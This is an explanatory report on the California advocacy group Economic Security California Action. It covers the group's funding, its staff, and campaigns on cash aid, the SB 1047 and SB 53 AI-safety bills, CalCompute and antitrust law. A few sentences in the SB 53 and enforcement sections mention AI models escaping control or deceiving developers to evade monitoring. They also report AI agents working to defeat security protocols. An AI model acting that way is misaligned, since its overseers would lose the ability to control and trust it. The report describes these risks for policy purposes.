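# Economic Security California Action: structure, leadership and California AI campaigns

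## What is Economic Security California Action, and who runs and funds it?

Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) is an advocacy group that lobbies the California legislature on economic policy. It campaigns for cash payments and tax credits for low-income families, stronger antitrust law and, since 2024, rules on artificial intelligence. It co-sponsored California's two main bills on the safety of the most capable AI models: SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. The group has a handful of staff. It belongs to a national organization, the Economic Security Project, whose board chair is the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes.

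### Four names, two corporations

Four similar names appear in the group's press releases and filings. The Economic Security Project (ESP) is a charity based in New York, and ESP Action is its lobbying arm. Economic Security California is the charity's California branch, and ESCAA is ESP Action's California counterpart.

ESP and ESP Action are separate organizations because of tax law. ESP is a 501(c)(3), a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts. In return, it must stay out of elections and limit its lobbying. For a charity of ESP's size that has chosen to have its lobbying measured by spending, the limit is $225,000 plus 5 percent of everything it spends above $1.5 million. ESP spent $10,157,438 in 2024, so it could have spent up to $657,872 on lobbying. Economic Security Project's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year lists $188. ESP Action is a 501(c)(4), a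 social welfare organization, which can lobby without a limit but cannot offer its donors a deduction. The two organizations' California web pages reflect this division, with ESP's leading with reports and policy blueprints and ESP Action's with statements on bills.

It is less clear whether ESCAA is a separate corporation. ESP Action told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that in 2024 it had "launched an affiliate in California" by that name, according to the copy of its tax return on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit filings. "Affiliate" suggests a separate body, but the rest of the paperwork suggests otherwise. A charity must list every organization related to it, and Economic Security Project listed only ESP Action. Both groups also answered "no" to the question about local chapters, branches or affiliates.

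ESCAA is most likely a name that ESP Action, Inc. uses for its California work, with no board or tax return of its own. The federal lobbying records show no separate California body. ESP Action registered with Congress as "Economic Security Project Action, Inc. and its Affiliates", but Economic Security Project Action's *Lobbying Registration* (2020) lists only the charity as an affiliated organization, and the registration took effect more than three years before the California launch. ProPublica's lobbying database shows that the group was still lobbying Congress under the same name in early 2024, on the child tax credit and the earned income tax credit. A corporation formed after 2024 would not appear in these filings, so a little doubt remains.

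If that reading is right, ESP Action's seven directors are legally responsible for ESCAA. They are Hughes, Dorian Warren, Felicia Wong, Natalie Foster, Aisha Nyandoro, Ben Chin and Sabeel Rahman. The first five are also the charity's entire board. Foster is president and Taylor Jo Isenberg is executive director of both organizations. ESP Action has no employees of its own and uses ESP's staff, at a cost of $1,456,293 in 2024.

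### What it spends and who pays

The national bodies' financial figures in the table come from their public tax returns, as reproduced in ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Inc* and *Economic Security Project Action Inc*.

| Year | ESP revenue | ESP spending | ESP Action revenue | ESP Action spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $9.6 million | $4.6 million | $4.5 million | $3.9 million |
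| 2022 | $11.1 million | $10.8 million | $2.9 million | $2.4 million |
| 2023 | $11.2 million | $11.2 million | $2.5 million | $1.7 million |
| 2024 | $14.6 million | $10.2 million | $4.6 million | $3.6 million |

ESP Action's spending more than doubled in 2024, the year of SB 1047, but the filings do not support attributing the increase to California. According to the data on Siviq, grants accounted for $984,979 of the total. About half of that went to ESP itself, and none of the other listed recipients was in California. Nationwide, ESP Action spent $134,847 on advertising and $40,000 on outside lobbyists.

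Neither return lists California spending separately. ESP Action reported the launch of ESCAA and the SB 1047 campaign under a $1.8 million program that also covered its work on federal and state tax credits. The charity reported Economic Security California under a $2.5 million program that also included its campaign for Direct File, the IRS's free tax filing service. ESP Action could have spent most of the $1.8 million on the SB 1047 campaign, or only a small part of it.

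Donors are harder still to trace because the public copies of both returns omit their names. Foundations' announcements identify a few. In December 2020 the Hewlett Foundation, a large California grantmaker, gave ESP $1 million for a national campaign against budget cuts, according to Hewlett's *Economic Security Project* (2020). Marguerite Casey Foundation's *economic security project* describes support for ESP's work on public options, meaning government-run alternatives to private goods and services. The data company Cause IQ lists grants to ESP of $1,071,793 from the Hopewell Fund and $75,000 from the Surdna Foundation. All of this support went to the charity, and the public record does not show who paid for the lobbying on AI.

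InfluenceWatch's *Economic Security Project Action*, a profile on a site run by a conservative watchdog, describes ESP as a project of the Hopewell Fund and ESP Action as a project of the Sixteen Thirty Fund. Under this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, the sponsor sets up a restricted fund inside its own organization so that the project doesn't have to launch a new nonprofit, according to Sixteen Thirty Fund's *How We Help*. Arabella Advisors, a Washington consultancy, managed both funds, and critics call the network "dark money" because it discloses little about its donors.

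The part of the claim about Hopewell was once true. The Hewlett Foundation's *Hopewell Fund* (2020), which describes a $650,000 grant for ESP's antimonopoly work dated November 2, 2020, calls ESP a fiscally sponsored project of Hopewell. ESP incorporated three days later and has filed its own tax returns ever since, so InfluenceWatch's present-tense description is out of date.

The claim that Sixteen Thirty sponsored ESP Action is doubtful. InfluenceWatch itself says ESP Action was incorporated in Delaware in September 2018, and the group has filed its own returns since that year. A sponsored project ordinarily wouldn't incorporate or file separately. Sixteen Thirty may have sponsored the group before it incorporated, but the group's filings do not establish this.

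### Teri Olle and the California staff

Teri Olle has been the group's senior figure in California since at least 2020. Tax returns on ProPublica list Olle, under the name "Teresa", as California campaign director from 2020 to 2022 and director of Economic Security California in 2023 and 2024. Olle was also one of three lobbyists listed on ESP Action's 2020 registration with Congress, which covered the earned income tax credit and the child tax credit.

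Economic Security Project and ESP Action together paid Olle $179,336 in 2024, but their filings conflict on how much each paid. Economic Security Project reported that it paid $107,602 and ESP Action paid $71,734, while ESP Action reported the reverse. One return must be wrong, so the split is not a reliable clue to how much of the California director's time went to the lobbying side.

Olle's title has since changed. Economic Security Project's *Statement from Economic Security California on the California Budget Proposal* (2026) still listed Olle as director in January 2026, and a Politico item from the same year, reposted by Economic Security Project, gave the title as director of ESCAA. By July, the staff list on Economic Security Project's *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* had Olle as "Vice President, Economic Security California". In August, Economic Security Project Action's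 version of the page gave the title as "Vice President of States Strategy". A colleague, Kelli Smith, went from senior director of campaigns research on the July page to vice president of federal strategy on the August one, so this looks like a wider reshuffle of the campaign staff. ESP also has a program in Illinois, which would fit a job covering several states.

Neither page lists a California director, and the group has not said publicly who now leads the state work day to day. Judging by titles, it is most likely Mónica V. Lazo, the California campaigns director, with Olle above her. Mona Masri is California director of strategic initiatives, Kat Phan manages research and policy, and Loyal Terry is the legislative advocate, the usual Sacramento term for a staff lobbyist. Jenna Severson is the communications director, and her title doesn't mention a state.

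### Cash, tax credits and corporate taxes

The group's first cause was guaranteed income, which means regular cash payments to a chosen group of people with no conditions on how they spend the money. In 2017 Michael Tubbs, then mayor of Stockton, announced a trial at an ESP conference. It began in 2019 as the Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration and paid 125 people $500 a month for two years. Recipients were selected at random, which let researchers compare them with similar residents who were not selected. *Direct Cash to Help Californians Weather the Affordability Crisis*, part of an April 2026 policy agenda from Economic Security Project Action, reports that recipients were more likely to find full-time work, had steadier incomes and reported better mental health. This is a partner's summary of its own project, and it does not give the size of any effect.

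Other places copied the model, and Economic Security Project Action counts more than 60 guaranteed income programs in California and more than 200 nationwide. In 2021 the legislature put $35 million into a five-year state program, which pays $600 to $1,200 a month to nearly 2,000 people, most of them pregnant or leaving foster care. ESCAA has issued a statement on SB 333, a bill to create a guaranteed income for homeless high school seniors.

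Tax credits reach far more people. California created its own version of the federal earned income tax credit, the CalEITC, in 2015. It added a credit for families with children under six in 2019 and one for former foster youth in 2022. All three are refundable, so people who owe less tax than the credit is worth receive the difference in cash. Together they pay out over $1.4 billion a year to nearly six million Californians, though most CalEITC recipients get less than $200, according to the group. Nearly half of the eligible people on CalFresh, the state's food benefit, never claim the CalEITC, because they would have to file a tax return.

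Economic Security Project Action's *Corporate Tax Fairness to Fund a More Affordable California*, another part of the April agenda, calls the group's work "central" to tripling the CalEITC and establishing the young child credit. The group's California web page instead says it helped by "tripling" both credits in 2019, which cannot be right because the young child credit did not exist before that year. Neither source explains whether the amount paid to each family, the number of families or the total cost tripled.

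There is better evidence that the group took part. InfluenceWatch, citing the state's lobbying database, reports that ESP Action spent $97,890 in 2019 lobbying for a larger CalEITC, and a further $17,694 on Facebook advertising. The lobbying made up about 7 percent of ESP Action's spending that year, a serious effort for a one-year-old organization. The group calls its role "central," but the spending is evidence only that it pushed for the expansion, not that the expansion depended on it.

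For the next round, Economic Security Project Action wants three changes on the cash side:

- larger credits, with a minimum payment for the poorest workers and a young child credit that continues past age six
- automatic refunds where the state already holds enough information to confirm that a family qualifies
- permanent statewide guaranteed income programs for people at a turning point, such as a birth, release from prison or the loss of a job to AI

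On that last point, the agenda cites a Stanford study of payroll records. The study found that since the launch of ChatGPT, employment had fallen 16 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it had grown among older workers in the same occupations.

The money would come from corporations, and the main target is the "water's edge" election. By default, California taxes the share of a multinational's worldwide profits attributable to the state. A company can instead elect to exclude its foreign subsidiaries' profits, which rewards companies that book American earnings in tax havens. Economic Security Project Action estimates that the election costs $3.5 billion a year and wants to end it. It has also backed AB 1790, a current bill on the water's edge election, according to *Economic Security Project Action*, an entry in CalMatters' database of legislative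 records.

The agenda's second corporate proposal is a tax on companies that don't give their workers adequate health insurance. The third would replace California's flat corporate tax with graduated rates and cap the research credits and past losses that companies can use to lower their taxes. The agenda gives no rate schedule or revenue estimate for either proposal, and it doesn't address how large companies might restructure in response.

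### How a sponsored bill moves through Sacramento

In the California Legislature, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposed or champions it, rather than a legislator as in Congress. The legislator who carries the bill is called its author and decides what goes into it. The sponsor has no vote, but it typically helps draft the text, recruits supporters, supplies witnesses and negotiates over amendments. Legislative documents sometimes call the sponsor the "source", which is why CalMatters lists ESCAA as a "co-source".

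After introduction, a bill goes to one or more policy committees, which consider its substance in areas such as privacy or the courts. Sponsors usually testify at these hearings. If the bill would cost the state money, it then goes to the appropriations committee. Bills above a set cost go onto that committee's "suspense file", and members later decide on hundreds of them in one rapid hearing without testimony. Many bills fail there without a recorded vote on the merits.

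A bill that survives needs a majority on the floor (21 of 40 senators or 41 of 80 Assembly members). It then goes through the same process in the other house, and the first house must approve any amendments made there. Tax increases need two-thirds of each house, so the corporate proposals face a much higher bar than anything ESCAA has sponsored on AI. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house but has not done so in decades.

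## Why did an economic justice group take up AI safety, and what did its bills do?

ESCAA took up AI because of its concern about monopoly. It believes that a few companies took over earlier technology markets and that the same will happen in AI unless the state steps in. The April 2026 agenda from Economic Security Project Action puts Google's share of web search at nearly 90 percent and Amazon's cut of each sale by an independent seller at 45 percent or more. According to the agenda, four companies run 67 percent of the cloud infrastructure that AI tools depend on, so anyone who builds an AI product pays their prices.

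The group wants publicly owned computing power and rules for AI developers. Olle argued for both when the Assembly passed SB 53. When a few giant companies control a market, Olle said in Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025), "innovation and public safety are at risk". Public computing would reduce the dominance of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the rules would require developers to be open about the risks of their AI.

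This reasoning supports public computing better than it supports safety rules. Publishing a safety plan doesn't reduce a company's market share, and a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if it came from a small startup. The group connects public computing and safety rules through accountability. In Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), Olle complained that technology executives "had full control of AI" and no reason to look beyond their own profits or growth.

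### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. ESCAA co-sponsored it with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit, and Encode Justice, a youth-led AI policy group now called Encode. Unlike ESCAA, the other two sponsors worked on AI full time. Olle spoke publicly for ESCAA on the bill.

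The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. According to a later analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down before training such a model. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor.

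A new state Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offense. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

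California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also included CalCompute, the part of the bill closest to ESCAA's economic program. This section would have set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, but it would have taken effect only once the state set money aside for it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Some critics thought the evidence of catastrophic risk was too thin to justify regulation. Others feared that liability would discourage companies from releasing models openly, since a developer can't control how people modify and use a model once they download it. Business groups also objected that the bill singled out large models even though a small company could build a dangerous one.

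The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he took up the complaint about size, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not people used it in risky settings or with sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he did not rule out a California-only law based on "empirical evidence and science".

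To supply that evidence, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation.

### How SB 53 changed on the way

The April version of Wiener's next bill contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition, according to its *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). ESCAA co-sponsored the bill with Encode and the Secure AI Project, a group that works on AI safety legislation. In a joint letter, the three argued that AI engineers would probably be the first to know about a danger, but that broad nondisclosure agreements could keep them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects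 people who report illegal conduct, and dangerous conduct at a nearly unregulated AI company might be legal.

After the working group reported, Wiener added safety plans, transparency reports and incident reporting to the bill. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding yearly outside audits from 2030, according to its hearing analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). On September 5, a week before the Assembly vote, amendments removed much of this to address opponents' concerns.

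| Provision | Summer 2025 version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that triggers the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Power to update who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
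| Risk assessments for models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |

The loss of contractor protection matters because AI companies often bring in outsiders to test their models. The committee noted that auditors and "red-teamers", who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would have no protection under the bill. Dropping the audits also moved the bill away from the working group's report, which had stressed independent evaluation. However, one change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

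In its statement after the Assembly vote, ESCAA did not comment on the cuts. It is hard to know whether the sponsors fought them or accepted them to get the bill signed.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps SB 1047's computing threshold. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

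The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The definition doesn't cover discrimination, job losses or high prices, the harms closest to ESCAA's usual work.

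A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does in response, whether it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

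Developers must publish a transparency report for each new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law doesn't set a safety standard for any of this, so a company could adopt a weak framework and comply with it.

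Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also file reports.

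The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees are covered only by the state's general whistleblower law.

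Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

### Who supported it, and the votes

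Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, backed the bill in a letter to the legislature. It said that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and that it would formalize what Anthropic and other leading companies already did. Without a law, it argued, competition could tempt companies to scale back their safety programs. ESCAA also said the rules codified voluntary commitments. If both were right, SB 53 required little that was new and mainly stopped companies from backsliding.

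Labor unions, the University of California and many AI safety organizations also supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. These three groups called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. They also wanted the bill to make clear that developers had no duties regarding models that unrelated companies had substantially modified.

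Their best argument was about company size. The working group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, because small firms can build influential and risky models. Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, yet SB 53 reserves its main duties for the richest developers. The biggest change since the veto was in the burden on companies. SB 1047 could have stopped a release, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe what they do.

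The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, before Wiener added the safety plans and incident reports, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for the final law. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives the Assembly vote on September 12 as 45 to 7, but the roll call was not yet available. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 members in favor, probably because members can add their votes after the first count. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

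Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. His signing announcement presented it as a response to the working group's recommendations and a model for a nation without a federal law (Governor of California, 2025).

### CalCompute is still a plan

The case for CalCompute is that universities can't afford the computing power that companies have. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quoted a *Washington Post* report that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 specialized AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. In 2022, companies produced 32 significant machine learning models and academics produced three.

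SB 53 does not build the cluster. It provides for a 14-member consortium inside the Government Operations Agency, known as GovOps, to design one. The agency's secretary appoints eight members from universities, national laboratories and the technical field. The Assembly speaker appoints three from labor, and the Senate Rules Committee three from public interest groups. By January 1, 2027, GovOps must send the legislature the consortium's report, which has to cover:

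- what computing infrastructure California already has
- the cost of building and running CalCompute, and possible sources of money
- who would govern it and how it would choose users and projects
- the state's technology workforce, and any partnerships with private companies

The cluster must include a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform, and the consortium must try to place the cluster within the University of California. The consortium dissolves once the report is submitted, and a later legislature would have to decide whether to pay for the machines.

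Under its last line, the CalCompute section, including the planning it requires, takes effect only when the legislature appropriates funds for it. GovOps had estimated that the consortium's work would cost $2.5 million, a small sum for the state, but the 2026 budget left CalCompute out, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, acknowledges that the official consortium cannot form until it is funded. Based on the text of the law, the January deadline does not yet bind anyone either.

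An independent group that had been working with GovOps formed its own consortium instead, with the agency's approval. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that it would publish a report by January 1 on who in California has computing capacity, who needs it and how they could share it. The members include researchers from seven California universities. The group could do part of the work the law describes, but it is a volunteer substitute for the consortium the legislature designed, and it has no computing cluster to offer.

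In November 2026, GovOps recommended that the state establish CalCompute as a publicly owned resource, partly so that independent researchers could test advanced models. It also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to outside verification organizations. The University of California, CalCompute's intended home, is considering its own AI network but has made no formal proposal, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). That same month, the university announced another deal with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT.

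ESCAA and its parent organization have described CalCompute as if the cluster already existed. On signing day, Economic Security Project announced that the law "creates CalCompute" and called it a cluster that "provides AI infrastructure" to startups and researchers. Olle said "we have an investment in the computing power", although the state had not appropriated any money. ESCAA's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) also welcomed the "creation of a public option for computing power".

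The April 2026 agenda repeats the claim seven months later, crediting SB 53 with having "created CalCompute". It describes CalCompute as infrastructure that "lets" agencies, researchers and small businesses use AI without the big cloud companies. A few pages later, it asks the state to "fully fund" CalCompute and describes what the cluster "would" do. The second description is the accurate one. The Secure AI Project and its allies had also been more accurate in a letter they sent during the campaign, which said SB 53 would "set in motion" a public cluster.

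### Enforcement and later safety laws

The safety rules took effect in January 2026. The next month, The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards at that level to guard against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it was confident it had complied.

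No public penalty appears to have followed. The dispute exposed a weakness in the law, which holds companies to frameworks they write themselves. Vague frameworks are harder to enforce, so companies have some reason to be vague.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the rest of the law is working, because incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office and the Attorney General must publish anonymized annual summaries, but only from January 1, 2027.

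California went beyond SB 53 in September 2026, when Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models and a state registry of AI auditors, as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The laws take up outside checking, which the legislature had cut from SB 53 a year earlier. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued the same month, cited both apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and cases of AI agents working to defeat their developers' security protocols. In November, the governor's office announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards.

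It is unclear whether ESCAA supported the September laws. Its April agenda suggests that catastrophic risk was no longer a priority. The agenda's technology chapter mentions SB 53 only as the source of CalCompute and leaves out the law's safety rules. The chapter's five priorities cover public computing, market power, personal data, data centers' costs and workers' rights, and none is a new measure against catastrophic risk.

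## What has it sought on AI, prices and monopoly power?

By 2026, the group's main argument about AI was that it raises the cost of living in California. It made this argument in an April 2026 memo, Economic Security Project's *AI & Affordability in California*, and in the technology and competition chapters of Economic Security California's *California's Affordability Policy Agenda*, published the same month. Of the four bills it backed on the subject, AB 325 became law in 2025, AB 1776 became law in 2026, and SB 1074 and AB 2564 failed.

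### AI and the cost of living

The group argues that landlords and other sellers use shared software to keep prices high together, and that retailers use personal data to estimate the most each customer will pay. It also argues that data centers need new power lines and plants, and that utilities pass part of the cost on to households. Only the argument about data centers has much to do with the frontier models that SB 53 covers. The others concern pricing software and customer profiling, some of which would work without recent advances in AI.

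The memo's rent figures come from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which estimated in December 2024 that pricing software cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023. The council put the added rent at $110 a month in Riverside, $99 in San Diego, $62 in San Francisco and $24 in Los Angeles. The memo applies these city figures to renters in general, but they probably describe only tenants in buildings that use the software. Spread across all of the roughly 45 million renter households in the United States, $3.8 billion would come to about $7 a month each.

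The agenda also reports that Instacart, the grocery delivery company, charged some customers as much as 23 percent more than others for the same item at the same store at the same time. That was the largest gap found in a December 2025 investigation by Consumer Reports, not a typical one. It is weak evidence of surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to charge customers different prices. The memo calls the program "AI pricing experiments", and a company can run such experiments by assigning prices at random, without using personal data. Instacart ended the experiments that same month after public criticism, a fact included in the memo but not in the agenda.

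### AB 325 and shared pricing software

ESCAA co-sponsored AB 325, a bill by Assembly Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry to stop algorithmic price fixing, in which competitors coordinate prices through shared software, with or without an explicit agreement. Suppose two landlords each have 20 empty apartments and 100 tenants paying $2,000 a month, so each collects $200,000. If only one raises the rent to $2,200, 15 tenants move to the other building and that landlord's income falls to $187,000. If both raise it, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go nearby, so each landlord loses only four tenants and collects $211,200.

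Normally, both landlords keep their rents at $2,000 because they fear losing tenants. Suppose both subscribe to the same pricing program. Each gives it private figures on leases and vacancies, and it recommends $2,200 to both. The landlords never speak, but each knows the other gets advice from the same program, so raising the rent is much less risky.

This is hard to prosecute because investigators usually look for communication between competitors. The Justice Department sued RealPage, a leading supplier of rent-setting software, and settled in late 2025. RealPage had to stop using competitors' recent data and accept a monitor, but it paid no penalty and can still use data more than a year old, according to Economic Security Project.

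Newsom signed AB 325 on October 6, 2025. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, it amended the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, to cover algorithmic pricing from January 1, 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *AB 1776 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2026), AB 325 "clarified" both that using a common pricing algorithm to further a price-fixing conspiracy is illegal and what a plaintiff must allege at the start of a case.

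Landlords can therefore still use pricing software. In the example above, a plaintiff would probably still need evidence that the landlords were acting together. SB 295, a separate bill, would have banned any pricing algorithm that used competitors' data, but by June 2026 it had failed a vote on the Assembly floor. The agenda calls California the first state to ban algorithmic price fixing. This overstates the change AB 325 made, because price-fixing conspiracies had been illegal in California since 1907.

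The Senate Appropriations Committee passed AB 325 by 5 to 2 on party lines, according to Economic Security California Action's *California Legislature Advances Bills to Democratize AI Access* (2025). Industry opponents warned that the bill would lead to many frivolous lawsuits. By September 2026, there appeared to have been only one lawsuit, by consumers against a network of gas stations, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* (2026).

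AB 325 does not cover surveillance pricing by a single firm. Suppose one of the landlords drops the shared program and instead uses each applicant's location, phone and likely income to quote one person $2,300 and another $2,000 for identical apartments. No competitor takes part, so there is no conspiracy. Older consumer law applies to some cases. Target, for example, paid $5 million to San Diego County's district attorney over prices that rose when location data showed a customer was near a store. But according to Economic Security California, no California statute bans the practice itself.

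### The gap in the Cartwright Act

The Cartwright Act has the same limit for monopolies. It bans "trusts", meaning combinations of two or more persons, so it does not cover single-firm conduct, or anticompetitive behavior by one dominant company. A supermarket chain big enough to drive out a rival alone would not violate the act, though two chains that agreed to do so would. When California sued Amazon for allegedly pressing sellers to raise their prices on other websites, Amazon argued that the act did not apply to it, according to the American Economic Liberties Project.

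Forty-five other states and Section 2 of the federal Sherman Act ban monopolization by a single firm, and California's attorney general can already sue under the federal law. Opponents of a new state law pointed to recent federal cases. Courts found that Google had illegally monopolized online search and advertising technology, and in April 2026 a jury found against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster. Supporters replied that the Supreme Court has narrowed the Sherman Act since the 1970s, and that only the most blatant monopolies lose in court.

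The Live Nation case supports both arguments. The Justice Department settled just before the trial, so states have reason not to rely on federal enforcement. But California and other states continued the case and won under federal law.

In 2022, the legislature asked the California Law Revision Commission, a state body that recommends changes to the law, to study the question. Eight panels of academics and lawyers advised the commission, and Economic Security California and its partners published a report on possible reforms. In January 2026, the commission unanimously recommended a ban on anticompetitive conduct by single firms. Its proposal used different wording from Section 2 and said California courts should not be bound by the federal decisions that had weakened Section 2.

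### How the COMPETE Act lost its private lawsuits

Aguiar-Curry unveiled AB 1776, the COMPETE Act, on February 17, 2026. ESCAA was one of 11 co-sponsors, alongside unions, consumer groups and the American Economic Liberties Project, a national antimonopoly group. The bill covered every industry, and its first version used the commission's wording. In May, ESCAA's lobbyist, Loyal Terry, called it "a commonsense solution to lower the cost of living" in Economic Security California Action's *California’s Antitrust Overhaul Clears Key Hurdle as COMPETE Act Moves Forward* (2026). The Assembly passed the bill 44 to 17 on May 27, according to the Office of Assembly Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry's *California Assembly Approves Major Antitrust Reform Bill* (2026).

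The California Chamber of Commerce made weakening the bill its top priority for the session. Its main legal objection was to a clause that banned a single firm from "unreasonably" restraining trade. Courts have traditionally applied that idea to agreements. For example, two competitors can't agree to raise prices, but each can raise its own. The Chamber and its allies said that no court or statute had defined a restraint of trade by one firm, so price cuts, rebates and loyalty programs could become legally risky. *California's Other Wealth Tax* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, added that the bill could discourage investment without helping consumers.

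Thomas Umberg, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, agreed with part of this and asked Aguiar-Curry to drop the restraint-of-trade clause, which the committee's analysis also described as too vague. Citing "grave concerns" about frivolous lawsuits, he also asked for the private right of action to be removed, which would have let individuals and businesses sue under the new ban. The committee then advanced the bill 9 to 2 on June 30, according to *California Takes Antitrust Leadership Role* (Montoya, 2026).

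The Senate Appropriations Committee removed the private right of action in August. The American Economic Liberties Project blamed a multimillion-dollar campaign that the Chamber launched in July, which included seven-figure spending on advertising. That campaign can't be the whole explanation, because Umberg had asked for the same change in June. The Chamber's earlier lobbying may have mattered more, since it spent $3.8 million to influence Sacramento in the first half of the year.

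On August 30, the Senate passed the amended bill 30 to 9 and the Assembly accepted it 55 to 15. The table compares the June version with the final law, using descriptions from the American Economic Liberties Project and from *California Redefines “Monopolization”* (2026), a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Provision | June 2026 version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Prosecutors, individuals and businesses | Attorney General and district attorneys only |
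| Banned conduct | Monopolization and unreasonable restraints of trade | Monopolization only |
| What the plaintiff must prove | Market power | "Substantial" market power, with no definition |
| Dominance won through better products | No express protection | Expressly lawful |
| Defending harm in one market by citing benefits in another | Barred | No longer barred |

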